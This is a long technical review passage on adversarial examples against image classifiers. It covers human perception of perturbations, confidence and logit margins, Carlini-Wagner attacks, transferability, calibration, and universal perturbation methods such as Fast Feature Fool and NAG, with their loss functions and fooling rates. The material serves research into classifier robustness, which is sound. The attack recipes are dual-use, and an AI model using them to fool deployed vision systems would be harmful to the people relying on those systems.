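| Measure | Original alongside | Other clean images for reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ℓ2 norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
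| ℓ∞ norm | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

LPIPS did no better than the ℓ2 norm when people had the original image for comparison, and moderately better when they didn't. These results cover all the attacks, including coloured filters and pasted patches. For noise-like perturbations, when people had the original, the correlation was 0.81 for LPIPS, 0.75 for ℓ2 and only 0.05 for ℓ∞. The low ℓ∞ figure is weak evidence against that norm, because most of those attacks had the same ℓ∞ budget and so differed little by that measure.

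LPIPS relies on the type of network that adversarial perturbations mislead, so a change that nobody can see may produce a large LPIPS distance.

### Perturbations that shift people's choices

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* tested whether perturbations influence how people classify an image, which is a separate question from whether people can see them. The study used 38 participants and a perturbation budget of 32, which the researchers chose to be large enough to notice. They computed the perturbations on ten ImageNet networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Participants saw, for example, a photograph of a cat perturbed towards "dog" for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and had to choose between cat and dog.

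Any strong noise could cause mistakes in such a short glimpse, so some images carried the same perturbation upside down as a control. Flipping the perturbation keeps its size and texture but removes almost all of its effect on networks. In tests on two networks that weren't used to make the perturbations, the upright versions fooled the networks on 57% to 89% of images, while the flipped versions changed the label on fewer than 1.5%. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people also made more mistakes with the upright version, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, was 0.66, a medium-sized effect.

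In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a budget of 40, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the class the perturbation favoured more than half the time, which is hard to explain by a general loss of image quality.

An upright perturbation might still cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one misses them. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. They therefore designed further experiments, also without a time limit, using perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

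In the most telling of these experiments, participants saw two versions of one photograph, such as an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They judged which image looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture. This experiment had about 390 participants, and two related ones had a similar number each. Averaged over the four perturbation budgets, participants chose the image that the networks favoured somewhat more often than chance, with confidence intervals of 3 to 5 points above 50% in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two.

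At a budget of 2, people's choices in the cat and truck experiment matched the networks' predictions on 52% of trials. Those of a network that had not been used to make the perturbations matched on 85.3%. A participant who followed the perturbation on 4% of trials and guessed at random on the rest would score 52%, while a score of 85.3% would require following it on about 71%. The human effect is statistically reliable (Cohen's d was about 0.18) but tiny compared with transfer between networks.

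A viewer can show this kind of shift and still name every picture correctly. Suppose a photograph gives a viewer 100 units of evidence for "omelette" and 1 unit for "cat", and a perturbation raises the second figure to 1.2. The viewer will still call the picture an omelette. But if asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, the viewer has only the difference between 1.2 and 1 to go on, and will pick the perturbed one slightly more often than not. Veerabadran and colleagues found relatively few errors when people classified single images, even at a perturbation budget of 16. In the brain-imaging study *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), adversarial noise had no effect on the categories people chose, although the early visual cortex appeared to respond to it differently from ordinary noise.

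Other evidence that people and networks agree is more contested. According to *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people can often anticipate the label a network will give an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of that agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial features, made easier by a short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. Many of the disputed images were visibly strange, such as patterns resembling television static, so the dispute has little relevance to small changes to photographs. The paired design also makes such guesses less effective, because both images show the same scene.

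### Small perturbations that do change what people see

All these results concern perturbations computed on ordinary networks, not on adversarially trained ones, which learn from perturbed images computed against them as they train. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small perturbations from standard networks left people's category judgments highly stable. Perturbations within the same limits from adversarially trained networks strongly changed those judgments, often towards a category that the researchers had picked in advance. A person may therefore not give an image its original label even when the perturbation has a small norm. The assumption that people would keep the original label holds up well for networks like CaffeNet and VGG-F, which had ordinary training.

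Adversarially trained networks don't necessarily categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two such networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time, but this result is of limited use because two networks that always give opposite answers must average 50%. Results from 17 other adversarially trained networks on the same pictures are more informative. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

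### Fainter perturbations transfer less

Faint perturbations work less well on networks other than the one they were computed on. Luo and colleagues computed perturbations on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a VGG network, and measured top-five accuracy, meaning how often the correct class stayed among a network's top five guesses. When the perturbations were at most slightly visible, accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% on the network they were computed on. It fell only to between 40% and 60% on a different network, even with the most damaging of the other networks' perturbations. Accuracy dropped further as the perturbations grew.

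An attacker who has the weights of the target network can stop just past its decision boundary, as DeepFool does, with a perturbation far too small to see. A receiving network's boundary is elsewhere, often further away in the chosen direction, so an attacker who relies on transfer needs a larger perturbation to leave a margin. Budgets of 10 and 16 provide that margin, but a careful viewer can often find the changes. Experiments that showed people the images only briefly also used a larger budget, up to 32, to give the perturbations the best chance of transferring to a human observer.

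## Why the wrong label can come with high confidence

Confidence is lowest near a decision boundary, where two classes have equal logits and therefore equal softmax probabilities. A perturbation that stops just past the boundary produces a wrong label with low confidence. A slightly larger perturbation in the same direction can produce a wrong label with nearly 100% confidence.

### From a logit lead to a percentage

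With two classes, confidence depends only on d, the lead of the higher logit over the lower one:

p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

| Logit lead | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.3% | 99.995% |

Suppose the correct class leads by 6, which gives it 99.8%, and a perturbation reduces this lead by 4 for each unit of its size ε. The correct class still has 88.1% at ε = 1, and the two classes tie at the decision boundary, ε = 1.5. The wrong class has 88.1% at ε = 2 and 99.8% at ε = 3. Doubling the perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore makes the network as confident in the wrong label as it was in the right one. A perturbation that went only 2% past the boundary, as DeepFool's do, would give the wrong class a lead of 0.12 and a confidence of 53%.

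The example assumes that logits change at a steady rate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, checked this on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They moved in a straight line from each original image to its adversarial version and recorded the logit of the target class, which rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, staying flat at first and then climbing steeply.

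With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a class whose logit is 5 higher than each of the other 999 gets only 12.9% confidence, and it would need a lead of about 11.5 to reach 99%. The two-class figures are close to right when only one other class has a logit high enough to matter.

The usual budgets allow perturbations much larger than those needed to cross the decision boundary. A budget of 10, for example, allows an ℓ2 norm nearly 30 times that of DeepFool's average perturbation for CaffeNet.

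### The panda and the first measurements

The best-known confident mistake is the panda photograph that Goodfellow and colleagues altered with the fast gradient sign method. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. This change required the difference between the panda and gibbon logits to shift by more than 5. The perturbation changed 150,528 input values by less than one step each, so each had to contribute only about 0.00004 to that shift on average.

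That is a single picture, chosen as an illustration. The same paper also gives average confidences over whole test sets, counting only the images that the network mislabelled:

| Network | Images | ε | Share mislabelled | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
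| Maxout network, adversarially trained | MNIST | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the 0–255 scale, over six times the limit of 10 in the CaffeNet and VGG-F experiments. Perturbations that large push images well past the decision boundary, so the MNIST averages are a poor guide to confidence at the smaller limit. The CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled, and an ε of 0.1 was about a fifth of their standard deviation.

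The last row shows that a network can be fooled without being confident. A radial basis function network compares the image with a stored centre for each class, and its confidence falls as the image moves away from that centre. In a network built from weighted sums, a logit can keep growing as the image moves away from the training data. The radial basis function network's average confidence dropped from 60.6% on unaltered digits to 1.2% on adversarial ones, low enough to serve as a clear warning. But it coped badly with ordinary variation between images, and Goodfellow's group could not train deeper networks of this kind to a low error rate.

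A network can also assign high confidence to unfamiliar inputs that no attacker designed. Goodfellow's group gave their maxout network, a digit classifier, 10,000 images of random noise. On 98.35% of them it assigned some digit a probability above 50%, with an average confidence of 92.8%. This is partly because the softmax function divides 100% among the ten digits even when none is present. When the researchers replaced it with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, the share of noise images classified as a digit fell to 68%, but the average confidence on those mistakes was still 87.9%.

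### Setting the confidence in advance

Carlini and Wagner designed an attack in which the attacker chooses how far the wrong class should lead. For a target class t, it looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here Zᵢ is the logit of class i, and c sets how much weight the label gets relative to the size of the perturbation. The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the target's logit is 8 and the highest other logit is 5, the difference is −3. With κ = 0, f is already at its minimum of 0, so the attack can improve only by shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 5, f is −3, and widening the target's lead from 3 to 5 lowers it to −5. Widening the lead further doesn't reduce f.

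To keep every pixel value valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w instead. It runs a separate search for the smallest c that works. On a ten-class problem, a lead of 5 guarantees a confidence of at least 94.3%, and a lead of 10 guarantees 99.96%.

Carlini and Wagner used logits because probabilities can hide how close the boundary is. Their main test case was defensive distillation, a proposed defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T and then removes the division. With T = 100, the network learns logits roughly 100 times larger than usual. The absolute values of its logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change any label, but with two classes it increases a lead of 0.1 between the logits to 10, which raises the confidence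 from 52.5% to 99.995%. Confidence was often so close to 100% that the computer rounded it to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so several older attacks had no gradient to use.

The distilled networks looked robust for this reason, but adversarial examples still existed close to the original images. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image. With randomly chosen target classes and pixel values from 0 to 1, distillation raised the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the size of the perturbation had almost no correlation with the distillation temperature T (−0.05).

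### Whether confident examples transfer better

If transfer needs a margin beyond the source network's boundary, raising κ should make it more likely. Carlini and Wagner tested this with two MNIST networks of the same design, each trained on half of the training images. As they raised κ from 0 to 20, the transfer rate rose linearly to nearly 100%, where it stayed up to κ = 40. When the receiving network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. These were favourable conditions, with small images, ten classes and identical architectures.

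*Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics* (Li, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) reports a harder test, on networks that classify images as edited or unedited. The researchers altered 500 edited images so that the source network would classify them as unedited, and stopped each attack only when the wrong class led by a chosen amount. The table gives their results for Carlini and Wagner's attack, with a VGG-16 network as the source and a shallower forensic network as the receiver. Both were trained to detect median filtering, which smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The confidences are calculated from the two-class formula, and the last column converts the paper's decibel figures to the 0–255 scale.

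| Required logit lead | Minimum confidence on source | Receiving network fooled | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.4% | 0.09 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 50.6% | 0.5 |
| 12.5 | 99.9996% | 70.1% | 0.7 |
| 13 | 99.9998% | 91.2% | 1.0 |

Between the second row and the last, confidence on the source network hardly changes while transfer rises by 40 percentage points. But the perturbation also doubles in size, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the wider lead. The larger perturbation may matter as much.

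Greater confidence didn't always improve transfer. With a deeper forensic network as the source and the shallow one as the receiver, transfer in detecting resized images never got much above 20%. Li's group attributes this to gradients that had almost vanished. In the opposite direction, transfer with Carlini and Wagner's attack rose to 85.2% at a lead of 80, then fell to 80.4% at a lead of 100. The group suggests that some images had moved so far that they crossed the receiving network's boundary twice and received the correct label again.

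In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested transfer between all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks, including AlexNet. Raising the confidence setting κ improved transfer for Carlini and Wagner's attack and for a variant that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. But both still transferred much worse than the iterated sign method, which has no confidence setting. A single sign step transferred at least as well as the iterated version.

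Su's comparison doesn't show that confidence is useless, because the iterated sign method was allowed perturbations of up to 0.3, while Carlini and Wagner's attack minimizes its perturbations. That limit is about 77 on the 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's formulas. Su and colleagues also counted attacks that had failed on the source network, and a high κ causes more of these failures. At κ = 40, the attack almost never succeeded on a small MobileNet, even though this was among the easiest of the 18 networks to fool. Its logits presumably cover a narrower range, which makes a lead of 40 very hard to reach. The same κ can therefore be easy to reach on one network and impossible on another. In the median filtering tests, Li's group likewise needed a lead of only 13 on VGG-16 but used leads of up to 100 on the shallow forensic network.

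Confidence as a percentage is an even worse predictor of transfer than the logit lead. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) ran a 500-step attack on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, testing each image on the other two networks after every step. Confidence on the source network reached 100% almost at once, while the share of images that transferred kept rising. In one example, ResNet-50 classified three altered images of an arctic fox as "radio" with 100% confidence each time, although the logits for that label were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any unaltered validation image was about 52.

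The researchers also built the opposite case, in which an adversarial example transfers well despite low confidence. They raised the logits of two wrong classes together, pushing harder on whichever was lower. Both logits ended up far above the correct class's but close to each other. If they differ by 0.4, the higher one gets only about 60% confidence. Average confidence on VGG-16 stayed near that level while more and more of the images fooled ResNet-50. The attack didn't limit the perturbation's size, and the researchers discarded images that still didn't transfer after 500 steps, so these results don't show how often such attacks work under a normal limit on perturbation size.

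### Confidence on the receiving network

All these confidence figures come from the source network. The receiving network may be much less confident, because its gradient points in a different direction and only part of the perturbation raises the wrong class's score. Suppose the correct class leads by 6 on both networks, and a perturbation shifts the lead by 20 on the source network but by only 7 on the receiving one. The wrong class then leads by 14 on the source network, which gives a confidence above 99.999%, and by 1 on the receiving network, which gives 73%. Counting changed labels would not reveal this difference.

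The published transfer results for CaffeNet and VGG-F are counts of this kind. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trained a network to generate universal perturbations (fixed patterns that change the labels of most images) and listed fooling rates for both networks beside those of Moosavi-Dezfooli's group. Neither set of figures includes confidence. A limited literature search found no softmax values for images transferred between these two networks, so it is unclear how confident VGG-F is when a perturbation from CaffeNet fools it.

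Confidence can't be inferred from the fooling rates either, even on the source network. Mopuri and colleagues trained their generator with the loss

L = −log(1 − q)

where q is the probability that the source network still gives to the original label. (A second term encourages variety among the perturbations.) The loss is 2.3 when q is 90%, 0.1 when q is 10% and 0.01 when q is 1%. Once the original label has become improbable, there is almost nothing left to gain, and the loss doesn't depend on how the rest of the probability is divided. One wrong class could have 95%, or fifty could have about 2% each. The label changes in both cases.

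### Calibration under attack

A network is well calibrated if its labels are right as often as its confidence implies. Of 100 labels given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right. The standard measure is the expected calibration error, which groups images by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. If 100 images all get 90% confidence and only 60 of the labels are right, the error is 0.30. If an attack then makes every label wrong without changing the confidence, the error rises to 0.90.

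Adversarial training, which shows the network its confident mistakes and corrects them, reduces confidence in wrong labels, but that confidence can remain high. In Goodfellow's experiment, average confidence on errors fell from 97.6% to 81.4%. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same architectures, defining overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong labels. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered images. Under projected gradient descent attacks, the ordinary networks were on average more confident when wrong than when right.

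The average calibration errors on CIFAR-10 point the same way:

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Random changes until the label flips | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The figure of 0.67 for unaltered images is suspiciously high, so the ranking of the figures is more trustworthy than their sizes. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are usually both confident and right, which should make the average gap small. The paper's formula has an adjustable exponent that can give extra weight to the worst gaps, which may explain the high figure.

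Because adversarially trained networks are less overconfident, a confidence threshold could detect many of their mistakes under projected gradient descent, but it failed on ordinary networks. Against the random attack in the last row, which uses no gradients, thresholding worked about as well on ordinary networks as on adversarially trained ones. Grabinski's group concludes that adversarially trained networks overfit to the kind of attack they trained on and are not better calibrated in general.

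A network can have low confidence and still be poorly calibrated. Two architectures in the study had unusually low confidence with either kind of training, one of them because it rescales its features and final weights to a fixed length. Their confidence was low on both correct and wrong labels, so it did little to separate the two. Networks that shrink their feature grids in a modified way, or that learn the shape of their activation function in training, looked more promising because they kept high confidence on correct labels and had lower confidence on wrong ones. The evidence for the learned activation function comes from a single network.

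Adversarial training reduced both overconfidence and calibration error in the few ImageNet networks that Grabinski and colleagues could test. However, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated 326 ImageNet networks in *Beyond Accuracy* and found that adversarially trained networks tended to have higher calibration error than their ordinary counterparts. They note that the earlier evidence of an improvement came from ResNets.

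The two studies may be compatible, because calibration error also counts underconfidence. A network that is right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 40% has a calibration error of at least 0.25, even if it is rarely confident in a wrong label. Adversarial training could lower a network's confidence so much that it becomes underconfident. The network would then make fewer confident mistakes, but its confidence would be less informative on ordinary photographs.

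An attacker can also make a classifier underconfident. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes perturbations that reduce confidence in the correct label without changing it. In one example, ResNet-50 still labelled a photograph of a Samoyed correctly, but with only 2.3% confidence, which can be the highest probability when the total is divided among 1,000 classes. The paper argues that adversarial training mostly corrects overconfident mistakes and neglects underconfidence in correct labels, and it proposes adding images perturbed in this way to the training set.

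*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on how badly calibrated each confidence group of an already trained network could become under any perturbation within a given ℓ2 distance. The bound combines the calibration measured on ordinary images, a statistical margin for the limited number of images, and an estimate of how fast confidence can change near each image. If confidence can change by at most 0.05 per unit of distance, a perturbation of length 2 can change it by at most 0.10. The paper tests the method on 11 medical image classification tasks, where a doctor might rely on the confidence as well as the label. The bound is only as reliable as the estimated rate of change, which is hard to establish for a deep network.

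## Single perturbations that work on most images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern v that changes a network's label on most photographs. Once attackers have such a pattern, they need no further gradients and only have to add it to an image. The researchers set two conditions:

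‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition keeps v within the perturbation budget. In the second, P is the probability over natural images x, and δ is the largest share of images that may keep their label. With δ = 0.2, for example, v must change the label of at least 80% of images.

### Adding up small steps

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time:

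1. Add the current v to the next image. If this already changes the label, move on.
2. If not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra step Δv that takes the perturbed image over the nearest decision boundary.
3. Add Δv to v, and project the result back inside the budget.

The algorithm makes further passes through the images until the fooling rate on them reaches 1 − δ. With an ℓ∞ budget, the projection step clips each entry of the perturbation, as in projected gradient descent. Clipping can undo the label change a step has just produced, and later steps can undo label changes from earlier ones.

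The steps added up to perturbations that worked on most images, although nothing guarantees this, since steps for different images could cancel out. The researchers computed the perturbations from 10,000 training images, ten from each class, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. With a budget of 10, the perturbation for CaffeNet changed the network's label on 93.3% of validation images, and the one for VGG-F did so on 93.7%. The perturbations worked about as well on these new images as on the 10,000 used to compute them, where the rates were 93.1% and 93.8%.

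On four deeper networks, the rates ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 84.0% for ResNet-152. Which network was easiest to fool depended on the limit. With the ℓ2 limit of 2,000, VGG-16 had the highest rate, 90.3%, compared with 85.6% for CaffeNet and 87.0% for VGG-F.

Random noise changes some labels too. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) reports that noise with each value drawn at random between −10 and 10 had a fooling rate of 12.9% on CaffeNet and 12.6% on VGG-F.

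A network has many universal perturbations, and processing the images used to compute one in a different order produces a different perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group computed five for GoogLeNet and compared them by their normalised inner product, which is 1 for patterns pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. No pair exceeded 0.1, which the group took as a sign of diversity. Mopuri and colleagues, who developed NAG, compared perturbations from the same algorithm by eye and found them very similar. These observations can both be right because the inner product compares patterns pixel by pixel. Shifting a pattern of fine stripes slightly can bring its inner product with the original close to zero without changing how the pattern looks.

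### Attempts to reproduce the rates

Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 images and the same budget, but did not test CaffeNet.

| Network | Original fooling rate | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94% | 90% |
| GoogLeNet | 79% | 82% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 59% |
| VGG-19 | 78% | 54% |
| ResNet-152 | 84% | 73% |

Kühne and Tödtli reproduced the result for VGG-F well, but not those for VGG-16 and VGG-19. They had to work out several settings themselves. The original paper doesn't specify which trained weights it used, and it was not feasible for them to have DeepFool check the boundaries with all 1,000 classes. They also stopped after 20 passes instead of at a target rate. Their perturbations had the same fine green and magenta lines as the originals, so they attributed the mismatch to the configuration rather than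 a basic mistake.

The projection may also have weakened the perturbation. Kühne and Tödtli's pseudocode rescales the whole perturbation to fit the budget, whereas the original method clips only the values that are too large. If their program followed the pseudocode, a few large values could have kept all the others well below 10.

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports 84.3% for the original method on AlexNet, which is nearly the same network as CaffeNet. The original figure of 93.3% for CaffeNet may therefore be somewhat high.

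In the same comparison, the method reached a fooling rate of only 48.7% on AlexNet when it had 500 images. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group had earlier reached a little over 30% on GoogLeNet with 500 images, which they considered remarkable because that is less than one image per class. But a later method, which applies projected gradient descent to batches of images, reached 89.2% on AlexNet with 500 images. The need for thousands of images is therefore mostly a weakness of the original algorithm.

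### Fast Feature Fool: no photographs

Mopuri and Garg did without photographs. Fast Feature Fool feeds the perturbation to the network as if it were an image, and adjusts it until the convolution layers respond as strongly as possible. Filters that respond strongly to the perturbation should then send misleading signals to later layers when the pattern is on top of a photograph. The loss is

L = −log( a₁(v) × a₂(v) × … × a_K(v) )

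where aᵢ(v) is the mean activation of convolution layer i after rectification, and K is the number of such layers, five in both CaffeNet and VGG-F. Multiplying the activations encourages the program to raise all of them. Suppose two layers have mean activations of 9 and 1. Raising the second to 2 doubles the product, while raising the first to 10 increases it by only 11%. With a sum, the two changes would count equally.

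The program starts from random noise, follows the gradient of this loss and clips the values at −10 and 10. Many values soon reach these limits, where further steps in the same direction have no effect. The program therefore shrinks the pattern to half the allowed range every 300 steps and then continues.

This method had fooling rates of 80.9% on CaffeNet and 81.6% on VGG-F. It took about a minute per network on a graphics card, compared with about an hour for the original method. Fooling rates were much lower on deeper networks, at 56.4% on GoogLeNet and 43.6% on VGG-19.

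The loss uses no photographs, but Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images to choose which version of the perturbation to keep. In the follow-up work, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu took the images for this choice from an unrelated collection, which an attacker could more plausibly obtain.

An algorithm given the wrong kind of photographs can do worse than one given none. When Mopuri and Garg ran the original algorithm on CaffeNet with pictures of scenes from Places-205, its fooling rate on ImageNet photographs was 73.1%, almost eight points below that of Fast Feature Fool, which uses no photographs.

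The follow-up method uses the ℓ2 norm of each layer's activations instead of their mean, and shrinks the perturbation only when its values have nearly stopped changing. The rates rose to 84.9% on CaffeNet and 86.0% on VGG-F. During the computation, the network receives only values between −10 and 10, but a real photograph has values up to 255, and this much stronger signal can mask the perturbation's effect. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu therefore added the perturbation to artificial noise images with the same average and range as photographs, which raised the rates to 87.0% on CaffeNet and about 92% on VGG-F. Using real training photographs instead of noise gave 91.5% and 92.6%, so for VGG-F the photographs worked only slightly better than the noise.

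### NAG: a generator of perturbations

NAG trains a second network, called a generator, to turn ten random numbers into a perturbation. A fully connected layer and a series of deconvolution layers, which enlarge a small grid in stages, expand the ten numbers into 224 × 224 × 3 values. A final tanh function brings each value between −1 and 1, and multiplying by 10 then keeps the perturbation within the budget without projection. Training changes only the generator's weights, while the classifier's stay fixed.

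The loss has a fooling term, which lowers the probability of the original label, and a diversity term. Alone, the fooling term might lead the generator to produce much the same pattern whatever numbers it receives. The diversity term discourages this by favouring a large difference between the probabilities the classifier gives when two different perturbations are added to the same photograph.

With 10,000 training photographs, 100 generated perturbations had an average fooling rate of 96.4% on CaffeNet and 94.1% on VGG-F. The standard deviations were 1.6 and 1.8 points, so the VGG-F result is no real improvement on the original 93.7%. Putting more weight on diversity lowers the fooling rate. On ResNet-50, cutting the weight of the diversity term to a tenth raised the rate from 86.6% to 89.0%, while multiplying it by ten lowered the rate to 76.3%.

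The generator's main advantage is that it can produce new perturbations almost instantly. Mopuri's group also took generators trained on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet and changed their input in small steps from one set of ten random numbers to another. The patterns changed gradually and the fooling rate stayed high throughout, which suggests that successful perturbations form continuous families.

The table compares the methods on CaffeNet and VGG-F, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 10.

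| Method | Inputs used in the computation | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | 12.9% | 12.6% |
| Fast Feature Fool | none | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Follow-up to Fast Feature Fool | none | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| Follow-up, with pixel range | artificial noise images | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Follow-up, with photographs | training photographs | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Original algorithm | 10,000 photographs | 93.3% | 93.7% |
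| NAG, average of 100 | 10,000 photographs | 96.4% | 94.1% |

### Shared directions in CaffeNet's boundary

A single pattern can work on thousands of photographs only if the decision boundaries near them have something in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group investigated this on CaffeNet, using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000. Their universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images, while random vectors of the same norm fooled it on 10%. The 10% rate is consistent with the 12.9% for random noise with a budget of 10, because that noise has a similar ℓ2 norm, about 2,270 at CaffeNet's input size.

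If the decision boundaries near different photographs faced in unrelated directions, no universal perturbation could do much better than random noise. The group estimated that a random perturbation would need a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical photograph, ten times the limit they used.

To compare the directions, they computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many validation images. This perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces at that point. They scaled the perturbations to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix.

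The singular values of this matrix measure how much the columns have in common. The largest corresponds to the direction the columns share most, the second to the most shared direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Three columns that all point the same way give singular values of √3 ≈ 1.7, 0 and 0, while three perpendicular columns give 1, 1 and 1.

The singular values fell quickly for CaffeNet but slowly for random columns, which means that a fairly small set of directions accounts for most of the boundary's orientation near photographs. To test this, the group took the 100 most shared directions, less than a tenth of a percent of the dimensions of CaffeNet's input, and chose a random combination of them with a norm of 2,000. This vector changed the labels of nearly 38% of a separate set of images, almost four times the rate for an unrestricted random vector.

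This is good evidence that the boundaries share directions, and it helps explain why a perturbation computed on a few hundred images can work on others. The group attributes the gap between 38% and 85% to the algorithm choosing the best direction within the shared set. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test how much of the computed perturbation lies within those 100 directions.

Valentin Khrulkov and Ivan Oseledets used singular vectors to build universal perturbations directly in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). They start from the Jacobian of a hidden layer, a matrix showing how fast each of the layer's outputs changes with each pixel value. Its leading singular vector is the small change to the image that the layer amplifies most. The largest singular value measures this amplification, and they found that it correlates with the fooling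 rate.

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, align a perturbation with the leading singular vectors of a network's linear layers, without using any images. When they had access to half of these layers, the success rate fell by only 4%.

### Where the labels go

Universal perturbations tend to push photographs into a few classes, even though the algorithm that computes them doesn't target any class. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group mapped this for GoogLeNet by drawing an arrow from one class to another whenever most perturbed images of the first class received the label of the second. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster led to a single label. The group suggested that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from anywhere.

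Mopuri's group measured how concentrated VGG-F's predictions were on a few labels. With the original algorithm's perturbation, 173 labels accounted for 95% of the predictions, compared with 257 for NAG's perturbations. "Jigsaw puzzle" and "maypole" were among the most common labels with NAG. The unperturbed validation set has 50 images per class, so a perfect classifier would need 950 labels to cover 95% of it.

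Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, used a more extreme case to challenge the explanation based on large regions. Their perturbation had a fooling rate of 97.4% on VGG-16, which then labelled 90.1% of all validation images "brain coral". If "brain coral" filled most of image space, random noise should also push many photographs into it. But when they added noise strong enough to change 42.7% of the labels, only 50 of the 50,000 images became "brain coral", no more than chance would give with 1,000 classes. They also computed perturbations using photographs from one class at a time, and the dominant label changed with the class they chose.

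These results rule out the assumption that only the size of a label's region matters, though size could still play some part. Zhang's group stated that assumption explicitly, which the original researchers had not done.

Zhang's group suggests instead that the perturbation overpowers the photograph. When they gave VGG-16 the perturbation alone, its ranking of the classes almost matched its average ranking for perturbed photographs. In the first few layers, the activations for a perturbed photograph were more like those for the original photograph, but in the deep layers they were much more like those for the perturbation alone. This describes how the label changes inside the network, but not why the network responds so strongly to a faint pattern.

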